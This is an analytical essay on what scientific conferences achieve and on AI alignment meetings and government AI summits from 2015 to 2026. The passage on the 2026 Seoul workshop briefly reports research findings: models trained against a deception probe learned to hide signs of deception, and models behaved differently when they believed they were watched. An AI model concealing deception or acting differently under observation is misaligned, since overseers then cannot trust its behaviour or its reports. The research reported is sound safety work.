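The people who attended the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 were unusually able and already interested in thinking machines, so some of them would probably have influenced one another without it. Much the same is true of the Macy group. To measure what a meeting adds, researchers need to know what similar people do without one, and they can't learn that from these two cases. In the past decade or so, economists and network scientists have made this comparison using a cancelled conference, randomly assigned rooms and records of who sat with whom. They studied political scientists, medical researchers, biologists, chemists and astronomers at ordinary professional events, rather than the founders of a field.

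### What a cancelled conference cost

The annual meeting of the American Political Science Association attracts about 3,000 presenters. In 2012 it was due to open in New Orleans on 30 August, but the organisers cancelled it with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. They had already published the programme, which lists the people who would have met.

Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, compared these people with participants in the three previous years. Since other things might have changed in 2012, they also followed a similar conference, the Midwest Political Science Association's, which met every April as usual. They subtracted the change in the Midwest group from the change in the New Orleans group. For example, if joint work had fallen by three percentage points among the people who missed New Orleans and by one point in the Midwest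 group, they would have attributed two points to the storm.

Campos and colleagues studied 17,467 people. On average, 15.6 per cent of those on a programme later wrote a new paper with someone else on the same programme. The cancellation reduced this by about 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 16 per cent. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. They detected the fall only in collaborations between people at different institutions, who had fewer other chances to meet.

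The cancellation had no measurable effect on how many papers people published. They may have found other co-authors, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The papers that pairs from the cancelled meeting wrote together appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on a list of 149. Campos and colleagues think conferences help people find better-suited partners. They found no sign that the cancellation did more harm to papers whose authors would have met in New Orleans, as might be expected if conferences instead helped authors improve existing papers by talking face to face.

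The 16 per cent figure may understate a conference's effect. About three in ten of the people on the programmes appear only as co-authors of a joint paper, and some of them would not have travelled anyway. The storm also cancelled only one meeting in an annual series, so people who missed each other in 2012 could meet in 2013. Missing a gathering that happens only once might matter more.

The same storm affected how much attention papers received. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Leon and McQuillin, 2016) studied about 31,000 articles and estimated that presenting an article at the conference brought it 15 to 17 extra downloads and raised its chance of being cited within two years by five percentage points.

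### Sharing a room

Most participants at a conference of thousands never speak to one another. A randomised experiment at Harvard Medical School tested the effect of contact more directly. In early 2012 the school offered up to $800,000 for new uses of medical imaging and required applicants to attend one of three evening meetings. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people to discuss posters of their ideas for 90 minutes. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so the main advantage of sharing a room was having met.

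Nineteen of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room applied for a grant together, compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs who attended on the same night but in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that sharing a room made a joint application 75 per cent more likely. At the rate for pairs in different rooms, about 11 of the 19 would have applied together anyway, so the result depends on about eight extra pairs. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore very wide, from 4 to 112 per cent, and in the simplest comparison the effect is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Reviewers gave applications by same-room pairs about the same scores as other applications.

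This is still the best evidence that contact itself can start a collaboration, because who met was random. It also shows that this seldom happens, since two-thirds of the applications included only one person who had been at the meetings.

Organisers can get much larger effects if they use smaller groups and ask for a result on the spot. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American funder, runs three-day meetings called Scialogs, each for about 50 early-career scientists. They talk in groups of about ten and in groups of three or four, and at the end they can form teams to write proposals. The funder supports five to eight of these. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) analysed four of the meetings, with 254 participants. Pairs who wrote a proposal together had spent 63 per cent more time together than pairs who did not, when time in small groups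 was weighted more heavily. The difference was equivalent to 15 more minutes in a group of four.

The organisers assigned the groups using a program that mixed disciplines and methods and kept apart people who already had professional connections. Because the assignment was not random, Zajdela and colleagues compared one meeting's schedule with 2,500 others that had scored about as well. The eventual teammates would have had less contact under more than 99 per cent of these alternatives than they had under the real schedule. Among pairs who had not known each other, the odds of a joint proposal were almost nine times as high if they had shared a small group (0.15) as if they had not (0.017).

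The Scialog effect is so much larger than Harvard's partly because Scialog participants had to choose partners before they went home, whereas Harvard applicants had about five weeks and could ask any colleague. Scialog's funder also prohibited some pairs who had worked together before, which pushed people towards new partners. The Scialog study is good evidence that organisers can influence who works with whom, but it doesn't show that the resulting teams are better. Neither the amount of contact nor previous acquaintance had a significant effect on whether a proposal won money.

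Zajdela and colleagues also offer a mathematical model in which scientists behave like molecules and the meeting acts as a catalyst. Let *P* be the probability that two people will collaborate, and *i* the intensity of their contact as a fraction of the maximum. In the simplest version, *P* changes at the rate

*S* × *i* × (1 − *P*) − *W* × *P* × (1 − *i*)

where *S* is the speed at which contact builds up the probability and *W* the speed at which it fades. If *S* is 0.5, *W* is 1 and contact is at half its maximum, the two terms balance when *P* is one-third. Once the pair stop talking, *i* is zero and *P* falls back towards zero, as if they had forgotten each other. The version they prefer adds a threshold. A pair who talk intensely enough for long enough move into a state in which *P* stays high after the conversation ends.

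If this is right, a short discussion among four people can achieve something that many hours in a lecture hall cannot. The preferred version of the model fits well, with 84 of 85 data points inside its predicted range, but its parameters came from the same four meetings. The teams also formed before the participants left, so the data can't show how long such a memory lasts. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) extends the analysis of Scialogs to teams of three. This requires more than records of pairs, since three people may each have met the other two without all three ever sitting in the same group.

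### Whether the contact lasts

*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the Harvard participants for longer, counting the papers they published between 2013 and 2018. The researchers had given everyone an electronic badge that recorded who stood face to face with whom, and they analysed the 306 people whose badges worked, who made up 15,817 pairs. On average, sharing a room had no detectable effect on the number of papers a pair wrote together (an estimated decrease of 0.007 papers per pair, with a standard error of 0.014). An evening's contact had led to a few more grant applications, but generally not to lasting partnerships.

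Spending a week together may have a larger effect. The Gordon Research Conferences each bring 80 to 150 scientists to a remote site for a week to discuss one topic, with free afternoons and a single programme of talks. In *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, Chai and Freeman (2019) tracked 1,254 people who attended 15 of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee with one or two researchers who did not attend but had similar interests, experience and publications.

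Attendees who had never written with anyone else at the conference had 9.4 per cent more collaborations with other attendees afterwards than their matches did. For those who already had co-authors there, the figure was 19.5 per cent. The total number of collaborations hardly changed, so, as in political science, the conference seems to have affected whom people worked with more than how much they collaborated.

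These percentages cannot be compared directly with the 16 per cent from New Orleans, because Chai and Freeman used the logarithm of the number of papers plus one. They did so because many scientists wrote no papers with other attendees. For someone who would otherwise have written none in a given year, a rise of 9.4 per cent means about 0.09 papers, or about nine among a hundred such people. If the estimate is right, that is a worthwhile gain from a week.

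One reason to doubt this result is that scientists apply to attend a Gordon conference, and those who want new partners are more likely to apply. Chai and Freeman had hoped to compare attendees with people who were accepted but did not come, but the organisers' privacy concerns prevented this. Instead they predicted attendance from each person's career stage, distance from the venue and similarity to the typical attendee. This removes the bias only if these factors affect collaboration solely through attendance. That is unlikely for career stage, since younger scientists have more reason to look for partners whether or not they attend. Also, when Chai and Freeman analysed everyone together, the effect on collaborations between attendees was slightly negative and not significant. Their separate analysis of people without earlier ties used a different method, which compared them with their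 matches only after the conference.

The evidence for repeated contact is more consistent. At Harvard, people who had published together were about 12 percentage points more likely to apply together, a far stronger association than the effect of sharing a room. Gordon attendees with more earlier collaborations at the conference also formed more new ones. Neither comparison proves that repeated contact helps, because people who work well together have other reasons to continue.

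*The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* comes closer to isolating the effect. It uses differences in when scientists served on the panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Pairs cited each other more after serving together, and the effect lasted up to ten years and increased with the number of times they had met. The Macy conferences, with their standing core group, were more like these panels than like a single evening at Harvard. But a citation shows only that someone used or acknowledged a colleague's work, which is much less than the joint research across disciplines that Mead hoped for.

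Gordon attendees who had published for ten years or less were also 64 per cent more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with other attendees. This makes sense, because established scientists already know many of the people they might work with. The original Macy members were mostly established in their professions, so this evidence suggests that a conference was less likely to change whom they worked with than it would have been for newer researchers.

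### Near and distant fields

Most of the measured gains are between people whose interests were already close, although organisers often mix disciplines because they expect distant ideas to combine in useful ways. The political science conference grouped papers into 52 main themes, and Campos and colleagues estimate that holding it roughly doubled the chance of a later collaboration with someone in the same theme. They found no significant effect on collaborations between themes. The contrast is weaker when they count only people who were certain to attend, such as sole authors and session chairs. For them, the estimated loss without the conference was 1.2 percentage points within themes and 1.9 between them, and neither was significant at the 5 per cent level.

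Harvard's results are clearer. The counts below come from the percentages that Boudreau and colleagues report, so some of the totals are approximate.

| Pairs who attended on the same night | Applied together: same room | Applied together: different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,400 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,900 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,600 (0.14%) |

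Sharing a room affected only pairs from the same clinical area, such as two neurologists or two cancer researchers. The grant was meant to bring imaging specialists together with clinicians who knew the medical problems, but sharing a room had no larger effect on those pairs than on pairs of clinicians. Participants had only 90 minutes, and people from the same area can judge each other's ideas quickly.

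The pattern changed over six years, but the evidence for this is limited. Lane and colleagues distinguish complete, partial and no overlap between two people's clinical areas. For example, a neurologist partly overlaps with someone whose proposal covers both neurology and endocrinology. They estimate that partly overlapping pairs who talked at the meeting later wrote 1.2 more papers together than similar pairs who did not talk, but the confidence interval runs from 0.2 fewer papers to 2.6 more. Only 1.9 per cent of the pairs, about 300, overlapped partly. Each of these pairs must include someone whose proposal covered two areas, and just over 4 per cent of proposals did, so the finding depends on about 13 scientists.

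Pairs from the same clinical area wrote about one fewer paper together if they had talked. Lane and colleagues give a confidence interval for this difference that excludes zero, but the standard error in their regression results implies one that includes it. They also found that same-area pairs who talked cited each other about three fewer times, which they attribute to rivalry. Scientists in the same area compete for grants and recognition, and a conversation may reveal that they are working on the same thing. This explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect should not be taken literally, because the model predicts that these pairs cite each other fewer than zero times.

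Lane and colleagues' better evidence for a middle distance comes from the subject keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. They checked how often one scientist's later papers carried keywords that had previously appeared only in the other's. Among pairs who had shared between 3 and 11 keywords before the meeting, talking raised the proportion of such borrowed keywords from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent. That is about six keywords per scientist, as many as a single paper usually has. These pairs made up about a third of the total, so the result does not depend on a handful of people. Talking had no clear effect on pairs who had shared more keywords or fewer.

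A meeting between fields might therefore help people learn from each other even if it doesn't make them co-authors. The drawbacks of working across fields may appear later, when they try to publish. Lane and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, *Prominent but Less Productive*, and its title suggests that interdisciplinary work makes scientists better known but reduces their output. Whether an organiser judges a project a success could therefore depend on whether they count papers or readers.

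None of these studies included people whose fields were as far apart as Wiener's and Mead's. The Harvard participants were all medical or life-science researchers interested in imaging, and the political scientists belonged to one profession. If 90 minutes was too short for a neurologist and a cancer researcher to start a project, it would presumably be far too short for a mathematician and an anthropologist. But this is an extrapolation, and the Macy group had 21 days together.

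### What counts of papers leave out

Researchers count joint papers, citations and grant applications because databases record them. These measures would miss much of what happened at Dartmouth. The workshop's clearest result was the geometry prover by Gelernter, who did not attend, so a study of pairs of participants would not have counted it. Such a study would also have missed McCarthy's suggestion to Ray Solomonoff, which led to no joint paper.

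Chai and Freeman found similar cases when they interviewed 18 life scientists. One researcher in France had heard about microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, in a train station on the way to a conference, well before anyone published on them. The researcher valued conversations in corridors and over coffee more than anything else at a conference. Such news can change what a laboratory works on next, but a list of co-authors would not show it.

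The measures are even less informative about whether a field has chosen the right problem. If a conference persuaded everyone to work on a mistaken idea, they would write more joint papers and cite each other more often, and the conference would look like a success. Citations can also mislead for a long time. In the 1970s and 1980s, they would have heavily favoured symbolic AI over neural networks, which the leading systems now use. Even the six years that Lane and colleagues waited would have been far too short to correct that judgement.

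Averages also hide rare events. Suppose one specialised conference in a thousand starts an important new field. A study of 15 conferences, the number Chai and Freeman examined, would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of including one. Even if it did, the few people involved would barely affect an average over more than a thousand attendees. A study could therefore find that a typical meeting has a small effect even if a few meetings have had very large ones.

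## What meetings on AI alignment have done since 2015

A meeting can recruit people to a subject, help them agree on priorities, produce research, or influence governments and companies. Few meetings do all four well. Dartmouth produced very little of the research McCarthy wanted from it, though the Macy conferences did give Fremont-Smith plenty of the conversation he was after. Most organisers of alignment meetings have stated their aims, which can be compared with what followed.

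| Meeting | Organiser | Attendance | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | About 80 | Open letter and research priorities |
| Asilomar, California, January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Nearly 160 | 23 principles |
| First Alignment Workshop, San Francisco, February 2023 | Researchers at AI companies and universities | 80 | Talks and contacts |
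| First ILIAD conference, Berkeley, August 2024 | Researchers with a mathematical approach to alignment | About 120 | Nine papers |
| Singapore, April 2025 | Singapore's government | More than 100 | List of research priorities |

### Recruiting AI researchers in Puerto Rico

According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a post by the organisers of the ILIAD conference, much of the early work on alignment was done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, and on internet forums. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, tried to involve the people who were building AI. In January 2015 it invited them to meet specialists in economics, law and ethics over a long weekend in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge supported the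 meeting.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a meeting to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls". The eleven scientific organisers included Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They kept journalists out and asked participants not to share a talk without the speaker's permission. The four main sessions lasted three hours each and covered the economy, human-level AI, a possible "intelligence explosion" (in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves), and law and ethics. Only the session on the intelligence explosion dealt mainly with whether people could keep a very capable machine safe. On both full days, the organisers left more than two hours after lunch for small groups or free time on the beach.

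By 11 January, six days after the last session, more than 70 researchers had signed an open letter calling for more work on robust and beneficial AI, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included DeepMind's founders and the president of the main American association for AI research. But signing takes almost no effort, and several signatories had helped to organise the meeting, so the letter is better evidence that these people were already sympathetic than that the meeting persuaded them.

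The grants that followed are better evidence of recruitment. Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference, soon gave the institute money for research. In January 2017 the institute brought its grant winners to Asilomar for a two-day workshop, and the programme in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists 25 of them as speakers. Eighteen spoke on technical subjects such as how a machine could learn what people value or how to verify that a program is safe.

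Fourteen of the 25 grant winners are not among the 79 people named in the caption to the Puerto Rico group photograph. The caption may be incomplete, but the grants evidently reached well beyond the original guests, to university AI researchers such as Percy Liang of Stanford and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon. Other winners were already working on the subject before the meeting, such as Nick Bostrom, who had published a book on the dangers of superintelligent machines.

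Some guests at the Asilomar meeting later became very influential. Dario Amodei, for example, spoke on two panels and went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic. But he was already working on safety at OpenAI when he attended, so his later career is weak evidence that the meeting changed anything.

### Recruiting from machine learning and other sciences

The Alignment Workshops have recruited more narrowly. The first, in February 2023, brought together 80 prominent machine learning researchers. FAR.AI, the safety research organisation that now runs the series, includes eight workshops up to July 2026 in its *Past Events* list. Five took place alongside major machine learning conferences, when many of the people the organisers wanted were already in town.

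*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that more than 300 researchers attended, and admission has remained selective. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, kyungeunlim describes being surprised at how high the bar was for the London workshop in March 2026. The series has also become less purely technical. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists policymakers among the more than 200 attendees. The growth in attendance is consistent with successful recruitment, but interest in AI was growing everywhere in these years, and attendance figures can't show who changed their research.

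The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, looked for people outside machine learning for an invitation-only Alignment Conference in London. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, announced the conference in August 2025 on a forum for users of Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs. He wanted experts in software verification and several areas of theory, "including people who have not worked in the space before" (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). One forum member asked why complexity theory was included.

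Irving answered by linking to a list of research problems. In his keynote at the conference, which colleagues wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he argued that researchers respond to well-posed problems, so anyone who wants help from another discipline should write the problems down in that discipline's language. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* does this, with separate questions for each discipline. Irving's team tried to find the problem first, whereas the Macy organisers had paired speakers from different fields and hoped they would discover a common one.

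The conference accompanied the Alignment Project, a research fund that the institute and its partners had launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. So the meeting did not create the fund, but it may have helped people understand its purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 a project.

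These applications are the strongest sign of recruitment in the period, although a researcher might well apply for up to £1 million without intending to change fields permanently. The sums were also large for the subject. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of such work, and also Transformer's main funder. Another British agency had committed £59 million to a single programme on safeguarded AI.

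It is less clear how long the support will last. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute promised to open a second round that summer. *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he had left to co-found Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligent AI. Von Foerster's laboratory trained students in cybernetics and then had nowhere to employ them. People who entered alignment on a single grant could face the same difficulty unless universities, companies or later funders take them on.

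### Agreeing on priorities

The Puerto Rico letter came with a list of research priorities. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group whose members spoke at the conference, reported that both documents reflected many of the attendees' views, so the meeting probably influenced their content. The list is very broad. Its short-term priorities begin with AI's effects on the economy, and it covers law, philosophy and computer security as well as ways to make a machine do what people want. More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter, probably far more than would have signed if the list had been limited to alignment.

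At Asilomar, the institute instead sought agreement on principles. The conference followed the grant winners' workshop and brought in many more people, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), small groups discussed which basic principles "we could all agree on", and the result was the 23 Asilomar AI Principles.

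The principles clearly came out of the meeting, but they are not a research agenda. Someone could accept all 23 without learning which problem to work on next or how to recognise progress on it. Only one of the conference's eight panels was about the technical research agenda. Three were about policy, law and ethics, and two about the economy.

Singapore's government wanted to produce something more useful to researchers and their funders. On 26 April 2025 it gathered more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from several governments' safety institutes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes how they reached agreement. Eight planners, including Russell and the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio,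 wrote a draft before the meeting. They relied mainly on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs, and on lists of priorities that companies, institutes and academics had already published. The participants then commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the draft several times.

The document divides technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. These categories overlap. For example, an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could belong to development or to control, depending on whether one counts it as part of the system. The writers defined their terms in a glossary and declined to claim that their definitions were better than anyone else's. The Macy members had hoped for years to develop a common language, but the Singapore group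 needed one only for a single document, which was much easier to achieve.

Most of the priorities predated the Singapore meeting, which mainly showed who would accept them. That is still useful to a government deciding what to fund, because it can see that researchers at rival companies, and in both China and the United States, support the same broad list. The Singapore Consensus argues that competitors can share some safety research without much disadvantage, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. But contributors signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. A funder could also have found most of the items in the earlier reports, so it is hard to credit the meeting with any particular project.

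All eight planners joined a larger committee for a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, which gave the series some of the continuity of the Macy core group. Participants came from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth category, societal resilience, because misuse and malfunctions had increased and prevention no longer seemed enough. It also sorts the priorities into seven areas for policymakers, including loss of control, cyberattacks, child safety and mental health. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as granting an agent no more access than its task requires.

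The scope of the Singapore series therefore widened within about a year, though it still excluded policy research. The series does not appear to have retreated from alignment, since the 2026 priorities include tests that work even when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The document also acknowledges that better research would not have been enough to prevent many recent incidents, because developers could have avoided them with existing methods but lacked strong enough incentives to use them.

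### Doing research

The ILIAD conferences come closest to what McCarthy wanted from Dartmouth. The first ran from 28 August to 3 September 2024, and participants could propose and lead their own sessions. *Announcing ILIAD Theoretical AI Alignment Conference* states the goal as "finding the True Names of AI alignment", which roughly means finding exact mathematical definitions of the field's main ideas.

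The organisers saw cybernetics as a model. *Proceedings of ILIAD* lists it and game theory as fields that a conference and then a journal had "meaningfully accelerated or incubated". This is about half right for cybernetics, since the printed transcripts spread ideas that had mostly originated elsewhere. Cybernetics also faded as a field, which makes it an odd model for anyone who wants one to last.

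The first issue of the ILIAD proceedings contained nine papers and took more than eight months to appear. The organisers thought this was far too slow. They blamed their inexperience, the burden of the work, and their decision to assign two reviews at random to everyone who submitted a paper, which meant people often had to judge work outside their expertise. For the second issue, they planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and to finish within two months. The Dartmouth organisers published fewer than nine papers, but the ILIAD authors might have written some of theirs without going to Berkeley.

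*Announcing* sets out the organisers' plans for a third conference of 150 to 200 people in August 2026. The organisers have also started recruiting for the field. Gietelink Oldenziel's page describes new fellowships and an intensive course under the Iliad name. The stated reason is that little time remains and the field needs people quickly.

FAR.AI held a smaller workshop in Berkeley in April 2024 that had a more definite result, a joint position paper on what FAR.AI calls "Guaranteed Safe AI". It invited scientists who had already independently reached similar plans for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, and their prior agreement probably made the paper much easier to write. The Dartmouth participants, by contrast, spent the summer looking for a common project and never found one.

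The Alignment Workshops mostly help researchers share work they have already done. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises talks given to nearly 200 people on 6 July 2026. In one, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI described trying to train models not to deceive by penalising them whenever a probe detected signs of deception in their internal states. Raising the penalty mostly taught models to conceal the signs, although some settings produced honest work. In another, Lu Wang of the University of Michigan reported that models followed instructions at different rates depending on whether they believed someone was watching, and that the gap widened as the stated chance of being watched rose.

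Someone who heard both talks would learn that two quite different ways of checking a model can fail for the same reason. That might lead to new work, but neither result came from the workshop. Cundy's paper received an honourable mention at ICML, the large machine learning conference held in Seoul at the same time, so many of the same people could have learned about it there.

The Alignment Project pays for research directly. One of its grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, for Scientist AI, a system meant to reason about the world without pursuing goals of its own. The system keeps track of who made each claim, so it would record a post saying that vaccines cause autism as a fact about the poster, not about vaccines. Another grant went to a team including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives affect behaviour. Their project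 also considers what an AI system should remember or forget, which designers can choose for a machine but not for a person.

At the Seoul workshop, LawZero's Iulian Serban described a recent paper in which Scientist AI became more honest as it became more capable. The result would be important if it holds for larger systems. But LawZero was already developing the system when it won the grant, and the grant was only five months old, so it is too early to say how much of the progress is due to the fund.

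### Government summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its purpose was to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged in it that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that one source of danger was misalignment with human intent.

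The declaration sets out an agenda but no specific programme. The summit's practical results came mainly from smaller agreements and work around the event. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a discussion between governments and AI companies about working together on testing, and names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but not China. A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament adds that the government had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, launched the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and arranged for Bengio to lead a report on the science.

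Bengio's report became the International AI Safety Report, and the Singapore planners based their priorities on it. The British institute later set up the Alignment Project. These are the most important effects on alignment research of any meeting since 2015. The report is easier to trace to the summit than the institute is, because the government presented the report as one of the summit's results. The institute might have existed anyway, since the same government wanted both it and the summit. But the summit gave ministers a deadline and an audience, which help to start a new public body.

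South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits (Chambers, 2023). The AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024, still concentrated on safety, and leading AI companies promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. Britain also announced grants there for protecting society from AI failures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* later announced 20 projects, each with up to £200,000, on systems such as financial markets and healthcare. France's AI Action Summit, in February 2025, gave more attention to investment and public benefits. The United States and Britain did not sign its declaration.

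India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reports more than 500,000 visitors and a minister's claim of more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment. The attendance suggests a trade fair more than a negotiation. The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit 2026 emphasises international cooperation to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2026) lists the summit's seven themes: human capital, access, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, sharing AI resources, and economic growth.

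| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Endorsed the declaration at the time | 28 countries and the European Union | 86 countries and two international organisations |
| Place of safety | Main subject | One of seven themes |
| Agreement with companies | Cooperation on safety testing | Two voluntary commitments |

The New Delhi figure comes from Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), which found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The companies' commitments were a separate agreement, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as a pair of safety commitments.

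### Whether wider summits neglected safety

Safety clearly received a smaller share of the summits as they grew. It went from being the title and main subject to being one of seven themes, while the number of countries endorsing the declaration roughly tripled. But four summits are too few to show that the extra countries caused the change. Each summit had a different host, and AI became far more important commercially between 2023 and 2026.

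The list of countries at Bletchley suggests that the host mattered more. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were already there, and all endorsed a text mainly about the risks of frontier AI. A mixed group of governments can therefore concentrate on safety if the host makes it the subject. The subject may also have influenced which governments attended. A summit about access and economic growth is likely to attract governments that would see little reason to attend one on the alignment of systems built in a few other countries.

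Safety can also take up a smaller share of a summit without getting less attention overall. According to the two Singapore documents, the International AI Safety Report was backed by 33 governments in 2025 and 29 national governments in 2026. The counts may not be comparable, but both are close to the number that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The number of governments willing to support safety work seems to have stayed about the same, while a much larger group formed around other subjects.

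Alignment also had some place on the programme in New Delhi. On the summit's last day, British ministers announced the Alignment Project's first 60 grants and new money from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute must have chosen the projects beforehand, so the summit was only an occasion for the announcement. But such an occasion can matter to a company deciding when to donate, as it had to the British government in 2023.

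The later hosts also have a good defence. Wider participation was an aim from the beginning, because the countries at Bletchley had promised to broaden their cooperation and to help close the digital divide. India took up that part of the programme. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) opens with the statement that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Most countries have no company that builds frontier AI, and their governments have good reason to care about skills, energy and access to computing. By those aims, a summit that gained some 60 countries succeeded, at least in attendance.

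The weakness of this defence is that endorsing a declaration without concrete commitments requires little of a government, just as signing an open letter requires little of a researcher. The same criticism applies to the Bletchley declaration. That summit did more for safety because its organisers also arranged a scientific report, an institute and talks on testing, which needed money, staff and the cooperation of only a few participants. A host could arrange such things alongside a summit of 90 countries as readily as one of 28. The New Delhi organisers put more of that effort into investment and development.

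Technical and diplomatic meetings have continued separately. On 6 July 2026, the day of the Seoul workshop, several thousand people from more than 170 countries were in Geneva for the first United Nations dialogue on governing AI. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced there that Geneva would also host the next summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027. He wanted it to address developing countries' participation and connect rules more closely with science.

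Switzerland has since chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the summit's motto. According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), the summit will have two priorities, using AI for innovation and social progress and developing it reliably and responsibly. The second priority makes safety, broadly understood, more prominent than it was in New Delhi. Fabiola Gianotti, a former director of the physics laboratory CERN, will oversee the plan, with a budget of nearly six million francs.

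## Arguments for and against widening alignment research

Widening alignment research can mean bringing more disciplines to its existing problem or taking on more problems. A psychologist who studies how well people judge arguments between AI systems brings another discipline to the existing problem. A conference that gives racial bias and loss of control equal time changes the field's aim. Many people support both kinds of widening, but an objection to one may not apply to the other.

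### Adding social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, who both worked at OpenAI, argued that machine learning researchers needed colleagues who knew how to run careful experiments on people. Because people's values are hard to write down, one approach is to ask people many questions, train a model on their answers, and make an AI system do well by that model's standard. If people always answered accurately, the only uncertainty left would be about machine learning. But people have biases, lack expertise, and answer differently when the wording changes.

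Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose a traveller asks where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can judge both.

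Irving and Askell hoped that telling the truth would be the best strategy in a debate, but that depends on the judge. They suspected that debate would amplify a good judge's strengths and a bad judge's weaknesses, much as voting can. If eleven people vote independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 25 per cent.

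The AI systems of 2019 could not hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play their parts, as Simon's family had once acted out the Logic Theorist. In an informal trial, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. Each debater could make claims, draw rectangles and finally reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could also catch the liar by asking both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and an AI system might have no trouble lying that quickly.

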